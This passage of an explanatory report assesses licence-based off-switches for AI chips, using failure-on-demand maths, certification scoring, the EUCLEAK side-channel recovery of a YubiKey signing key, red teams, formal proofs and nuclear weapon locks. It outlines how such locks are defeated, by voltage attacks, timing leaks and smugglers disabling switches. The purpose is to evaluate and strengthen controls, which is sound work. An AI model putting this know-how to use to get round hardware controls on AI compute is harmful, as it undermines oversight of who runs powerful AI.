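A fault tree contains only the events that its analysts thought of. An analyst studying Nvidia's mining limiter might have listed forged firmware and stolen keys but missed the possibility that Nvidia itself would release an unlocked driver. Analysts can also overlook a cause that two branches share. Petrie's design is vulnerable to shared causes because its thousands of blocks are identical.

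### Switches that sit unused

An off-switch may sit idle for years, so a fault in it can stay hidden until a test or an emergency. Engineers describe this risk with the average probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that a protection fails when it is needed.

Let λ be the rate of undetected failures that would prevent a stop, and τ the time between tests. If the switch passed its last test *t* hours ago, the chance that it has since failed is about λ*t*. That chance climbs steadily from zero to λτ just before the next test, so its average is half the final value:

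PFD ≈ λτ / 2

Suppose the switch fails once per million hours, or about once in 114 years.

| Time between tests | Average probability of failure on demand | Chips out of 10,000 that would not stop |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.04% | 4 |
| One year | 0.44% | 44 |
| Ten years | 4.4% | 440 |

The approximation works while λτ is small. The exact figure for ten years is 4.3%.

Testing a deadman's switch is inconvenient because the operator has to let a chip's licence run out and confirm that the chip stops doing useful work. Renewing the licence every day doesn't test whether the chip would stop without one. Each test could also leave the chip unable to restart. If that happened in one test in 10,000, monthly testing of 100,000 chips would disable about 120 a year, compared with 10 for yearly testing.

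Many tests find only some of the possible faults. If a test can detect a fraction *f* of them, the rest stay hidden for the chip's whole life *L*, and the formula becomes

PFD ≈ *f*λτ/2 + (1 − *f*)λ*L*/2

If monthly tests detect 90% of faults and the chip lasts five years, the result is 0.25%, about seven times the figure for perfect monthly tests. Nearly all of that comes from faults the tests can't detect, so weekly testing would hardly help.

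The formula covers random faults only. It assumes that failures occur at a steady rate that has nothing to do with when somebody needs the switch. A smuggler breaks that assumption by disabling the switch on exactly the chips that the authority will want to stop. Let *a* be the chance that the smuggler succeeds. The chance that the switch fails is then

*a* + (1 − *a*) × PFD

If *a* is 10%, replacing yearly tests with monthly ones lowers the total from 10.4% to 10.03%. Tests also depend on the owner's cooperation. A smuggler won't present stolen chips for testing, and a dishonest owner who knows the date of a test can reinstall the original firmware beforehand. Even if the engineers at the refinery that Triton's creators attacked had excellent figures for random faults in their safety controllers, those figures would not have included the risk of an intrusion.

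### What certificates measure

Security certification is meant to address deliberate attacks. An independent laboratory examines a product against a published standard, and a government body reviews the result.

FIPS 140-3 is the American standard for cryptographic modules, which are devices or programs that store keys and calculate with them. It has four levels.

| Level | Main physical requirements |
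|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality parts |
| 2 | Tampering must leave visible evidence |
| 3 | A strong enclosure, and a module that erases its secrets if someone opens a cover |
| 4 | Detection of intrusion from any direction, and protection against abnormal voltage and temperature |

The standard is useful for the equipment that holds an authority's signing key. It fits an off-switch less well, because erasing secrets in response to tampering suits a device that protects its owner's keys. Petrie's main security block has no secrets to erase and would have to halt the chip instead. A module could meet every Level 4 requirement while the chip around it kept running after the module signalled it to stop.

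The other main standard, Common Criteria, lets the manufacturer state which protections its product provides, and the laboratory then tests those claims. An Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL) from 1 to 7 describes how thorough the examination was. The laboratory rates resistance to attack separately, by giving points to each attack it can devise. The scores in the general table for version 3.1 are as follows.

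| Factor | Fewest points | Most points |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 for a day or less | 19 for more than six months |
| Expertise | 0 for a layman | 8 for several kinds of expert |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 for public information | 11 for closely guarded secrets |
| Access to the product | 0 for unlimited access | 10 for access that is difficult to get |
| Equipment | 0 for standard tools | 9 for several custom-made tools |

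A product gets the top rating, resistance to attackers with "high attack potential", only if no workable attack on it scores below 25. Smartcards and similar chips have their own table, which scores finding an attack separately from repeating it.

For example, suppose an expert spends five months developing a voltage attack on chip 4711, using specialised equipment and a restricted manual. The attack scores 15 for time, 6 for expertise, 3 for knowledge and 4 for equipment. Access scores nothing because the expert owns the chip. The total is 28, and the chip passes. The expert then publishes the settings. A competent technician can now repeat the attack in a day with the same equipment, which scores only 3 for expertise and 4 for equipment. With a total of 7, the same chip would fail at every level. An authority needs to know both scores, because a smuggler with 10,000 chips has to develop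 the attack only once and can then repeat it on the other 9,999.

### A certified chip that leaked its key

Security keys are small devices that prove a user's identity to a website at login. Yubico's YubiKey 5, one of the most widely used, contains a security chip and a cryptographic library from Infineon. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) showed that someone with a few minutes' access to a YubiKey 5 could record enough of its radio emissions to work out a secret signing key inside it.

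The library used ECDSA, the signature scheme that Sony misused on the PlayStation 3. Each signature needs a secret number *k*, and the chip has to divide by *k* when it calculates the signature. Infineon's library did this with Euclid's algorithm, a series of ordinary divisions with remainders. With the small numbers from the Sony example, *n* = 101 and *k* = 12, the steps are

101 = **8** × 12 + 5

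12 = **2** × 5 + 2

5 = **2** × 2 + 1

2 = **2** × 1 + 0

Anyone who learns the bold numbers can work backwards to 101/12, since

8 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + 1/2)) = 101/12

and so recover *k*. On Infineon's chip, each step took slightly more or less time depending on the numbers in it, and the radio emissions revealed that time.

Infineon had expected attacks of this kind. Its library first multiplied *k* by a random number, so an observer could recover only the product. But the random number was small enough for a computer to try every possible value. Anyone who knows *k* can then calculate the signing key with one more line of arithmetic.

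The work took Roche two years, with long pauses. He couldn't choose or read the keys inside a YubiKey, so he first studied a programmable smartcard that had a similar Infineon chip and let him load known keys. The basic equipment cost about €10,000. He used a more expensive oscilloscope for the YubiKey but was confident the cheaper one would have been enough. Calculating the key afterwards took about a day, and he thought better software could reduce that to less than an hour.

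Germany's federal office for information security (BSI, 2018) had certified this chip and this version of the library at EAL6, the second-highest level, with one added requirement for handling flaws. The evaluators examined the chip's layout and attacked it both with and without physical tampering. They concluded that it resisted attackers with high attack potential.

The certificate covered only one version of the product, used according to its instructions, and gave assurance only as of April 2018. It did not rate the strength of the cryptographic algorithms. BSI recommended regular reassessment, for instance every year, because attack methods improve. It set the certificate to expire in April 2023.

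None of those limits explains the failure. The mathematics of ECDSA has not weakened, and the flaw was already in the library in 2018. The functions listed in the certificate included protecting keys against leakage during elliptic-curve calculations, so the evaluators missed a flaw in something they had undertaken to check.

Many other evaluations also missed the flaw. Roche estimates that the vulnerable code had been in Infineon's chips for more than 14 years and had gone through about 80 evaluations. If each had an independent 5% chance of finding the flaw, the chance that all 80 would miss it would be 0.95⁸⁰, or less than 2%. Either each evaluation's chance of finding the flaw was much lower than 5%, or the evaluations were far from independent. The 2018 evaluation reused results from 2015 and concentrated on a newly added part of the software, which is some evidence that the evaluations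 weren't independent. The evaluators missed the flaw despite having access to the source code, which Roche didn't have.

Renewing the certificate would not have solved the problem either. The BSI (2020) certificate for the same chip listed a newer library version in place of the one in the YubiKey 5, but Roche believes every version that existed at the time was vulnerable.

Owners couldn't repair their keys because Yubico does not allow firmware updates. Its *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03 Infineon ECDSA Private Key Recovery* (2024) explains that an update could introduce new weaknesses. Keys that shipped from 21 May 2024 use Yubico's own library, but the company offered no general replacement programme for older keys. Some affected keys were sold as meeting FIPS standards. Swissbit's *Security Advisory SB-2024-01* (2024) reported the same flaw in another manufacturer's security keys.

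Yubico rated the flaw as moderate, with a severity of 4.9 out of 10, because an attacker must physically have the device and usually needs other information, such as a password. That rating is fair for a login key, and Roche agreed that people were safer using an affected YubiKey than using none. The same flaw would be more serious in a locked AI chip, because the owner always has the chip. It could expose the device key that signs the chip's attestations, and Yubico warns that a recovered attestation key could make a fraudulent YubiKey look genuine. The flaw would not expose anything in a block that only checks signatures.

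A licensing authority's own equipment could be vulnerable too, because the flaw also affected the YubiHSM 2, a device that organisations use to store signing keys. An attacker would need physical possession of the device and a credential with permission to sign, which an employee of the authority might have.

### Hired attackers, proofs and dismantled chips

A red team is a group that the designer hires to attack a product as a real adversary would. Its most useful result is a working attack with a record of the time and money it took. If the red team finds nothing, the designer learns less. Suppose there is an even chance that a chip has a serious flaw, and the team would find it 60% of the time. After a search that finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls from 50% to 0.2/0.7, or about 29%. The designer can only estimate how likely the team is to find a flaw, and the failure of a team with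 three weeks and ten chips is weak evidence that an adversary with three years and a thousand chips would also fail.

Bug bounties pay outsiders to report flaws. They attract people with methods the designer would not have thought of, and they can run for as long as the product is in use. But because each chip costs $30,000, the manufacturer would have to supply samples. Someone who finds a flaw could also sell it to another buyer instead of claiming the prize. A method that unlocked 10,000 smuggled chips would affect $300 million worth of hardware, so an unclaimed $1 million prize is weak evidence that no such method exists.

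Petrie's security block is a good candidate for formal verification, the mathematical proof of a design's properties, because its rules are short. If *A*ₜ is the usage allowance after clock tick *t*, two of the properties to prove are

- if *A*ₜ₊₁ > *A*ₜ, the block has just verified a licence for its current nonce;
- if *A*ₜ = 0, the logic that the block controls is halted.

Designers can't test every case, because a 50-bit allowance and a 128-bit nonce together have 2¹⁷⁸ possible combinations, or about 4 × 10⁵³. They can still cover all of them with a proof, which is derived from the rules and doesn't require trying each combination.

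Like Forzani's tests, the proof applies to a description of the circuit, so it can't rule out a voltage attack. A proof that signatures were correct would not have revealed Infineon's flaw, because the library calculated them correctly while its timing leaked the key. O'Gara and colleagues suggest verifying how software behaves under different attack conditions, which would address part of this gap. They think proving everything is probably infeasible, but proving the most critical components may be worth the effort.

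Neither proofs nor tests on a prototype show that the factory built the approved design. For that, inspectors can dismantle a sample of finished chips and compare images of their circuits with the plans. If a fraction *g* of the chips has been altered, the chance that a random sample of *n* includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *g*)ⁿ

A sample of 300 chips has a 95% chance of including an altered one if 1% are altered, but only a 26% chance if 0.1% are. At $30,000 each, those 300 chips would cost $9 million. A backdoor in the design would be in every chip, so inspectors would need only one, but they would still have to recognise a few suspicious transistors among 80 billion. They would also have to pick the chips themselves, since a dishonest manufacturer could supply clean ones.

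### Nuclear weapon locks

Governments have worked on this problem longest with nuclear weapons. US designers call their goal "always/never", meaning that a weapon must always work when the proper authority orders its use and must never detonate otherwise. A locked chip has milder versions of the same two requirements, each corresponding to one of the fault trees above.

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters a code. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, where allied forces had partial control of some of them and an invading army might have captured others. Military leaders had resisted the locks because they feared a malfunction would disable weapons in a crisis, just as chip owners now fear that a kill-switch will stop their chips wrongly.

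Early electronic weapon locks used four-digit codes, and the most recent published category uses twelve digits. Later locks also limit the number of attempts. If the limit were five, a number chosen here for illustration, a guesser would have one chance in 2,000 against four digits and one in 200 billion against twelve. But someone who only wants to disable the weapon can deliberately use up the attempts with wrong codes. Most details of modern locks are secret, so outsiders can't check how well they would resist a skilled attack.

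Other devices guard against accidents. A strong link is a switch that normally keeps the firing signal away from the detonators and closes only when it receives a particular pattern of two kinds of pulse. One design uses 24 pulses, so a random sequence of that length has one chance in 2²⁴, or about 17 million, of matching. The pattern is meant to differ from anything a lightning strike or a burning cable would produce, so it isn't secret. A spy who knew it would still need the PAL code.

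A weak link is a part that the weapon needs in order to detonate and that fails early under stress, such as a capacitor that stops working at a certain temperature. Designers put it beside the strong link so that a fire heats both, and the weapon becomes unable to detonate before the heat can damage the strong link. A chip designer could use the same principle by making the circuit that performs calculations fail at a smaller voltage disturbance than the circuit that checks licences. An attacker who disturbed the voltage enough to corrupt the check would then have stopped the chip. The chip would also stop wrongly more often when its power supply was poor.

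American safety criteria from 1968 set numerical limits on the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation. Before a weapon receives its arming signal, the chance that a malfunction causes a nuclear detonation must be at most one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and at most one in a million in each accident, such as a plane crash or fire. If an explosion starts at a single point in the weapon's conventional explosive, the chance that it produces a nuclear yield greater than that of four pounds of TNT must also be at most one in a million.

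Engineers cannot confirm by testing that the probability of a detonation in an accident is below one in a million, because showing this with 95% confidence would take about three million accidents without a detonation. They rely instead on physical arguments and on combining protections. If each of two strong links had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing in a fire, and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be one in a million. Designers give each strong link a different pattern partly to make a shared failure less likely.

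The criteria cover accidents, so they don't measure how well a lock resists theft or sabotage. An AI-chip designer who adopted the one-in-a-million figure would need to specify which events it covered.

Whether a lock works also depends on the people who use it. Bruce Blair, a nuclear safety expert, said that the Strategic Air Command kept the codes for its Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros until 1977 because it feared being unable to get them in an emergency. The Air Force later told Congress that no such code had ever been used to enable a Minuteman missile. The two statements may be about slightly different things, and the matter remains disputed. If Blair was right, an engineer who tested only the lock would have found no fault with it.

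The closest parallel to a smuggled chip is the nuclear arsenal that Ukraine inherited when the Soviet Union broke up. Ukraine physically held the weapons, but Russia controlled the codes to unlock them. Ukraine agreed to give the weapons up in 1994. The locks may have made the weapons less useful to Ukraine, but the episode doesn't show how long the locks would have withstood a determined effort to open them.

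Most nuclear weapons stay under guard with an owner who wants the lock to work, whereas an AI chip's lock has to restrain the chip's owner. The nuclear precedent is therefore a better reason to set separate "always" and "never" requirements, as these engineers do, than to trust any particular lock. Buyers may also distrust a foreign lock, even one that scores well. When the United States considered sharing PAL technology with Pakistan, Pakistani officials worried that it would contain a hidden kill-switch.

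### What an assessment of an AI-chip off-switch would contain

A useful published assessment would have to let an outsider check its main conclusions. It would need at least the following:

1. **A claim that a test could prove false.** For chip 4711, this might be that a stolen chip does less than 1% of its normal useful work once its last seven-day licence runs out. The claim would name the exact versions of the chip and firmware.
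2. **The adversary.** O'Gara and colleagues distinguish attackers who spend little and fear discovery, attackers who spend heavily but still want to stay hidden, and attackers who spend heavily and don't mind being caught. A lock could be adequate against a cloud company in the first group and useless against a state in the third.
3. **Both fault trees.** Each probability would need a source, and the assessors would have to list causes that several branches share.
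4. **Tests of the whole chip.** These would use real AI workloads and include failed attempts. If 300 chips all stopped correctly, the assessors could claim with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1% would fail.
5. **The cost of attack.** This means the time, staff, equipment and ruined chips needed for the first success, and separately for each chip after that.
6. **The authority.** Assessors would need to rehearse a stolen key, a lost key and a long server outage.
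7. **An expiry date and a statement of interests.** Readers need to know who paid for the work, who chose the samples and when somebody will repeat it.

Some of what assessors find could help attackers. They could withhold the settings for an attack until the manufacturer had repaired the flaw, as Roche did by giving Infineon more than four months' notice. A flaw in the silicon couldn't be repaired, so the assessors would have to decide whether warning the authority's partners was worth the risk of informing smugglers.

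Ansari found no working prototype when he reviewed off-switches in April 2026, so nobody outside a secret programme could have completed such an assessment by then. It is unclear whether anyone has since. Published work covers parts of the list. Petrie's catalogue of attacks provides much of the structure of a fault tree but no measured probabilities, and Forzani's tests cover the logic of a simpler switch in two small designs.

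Assessors could practise on an existing licensing system. O'Gara and colleagues point to Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy a licence to unlock certain functions of a processor. A laboratory could buy these processors today and measure what it costs to use the locked functions without a licence. However, Intel On Demand doesn't switch off the whole processor, and its customers have less reason to attack it than a smuggler would have to attack a kill-switch.
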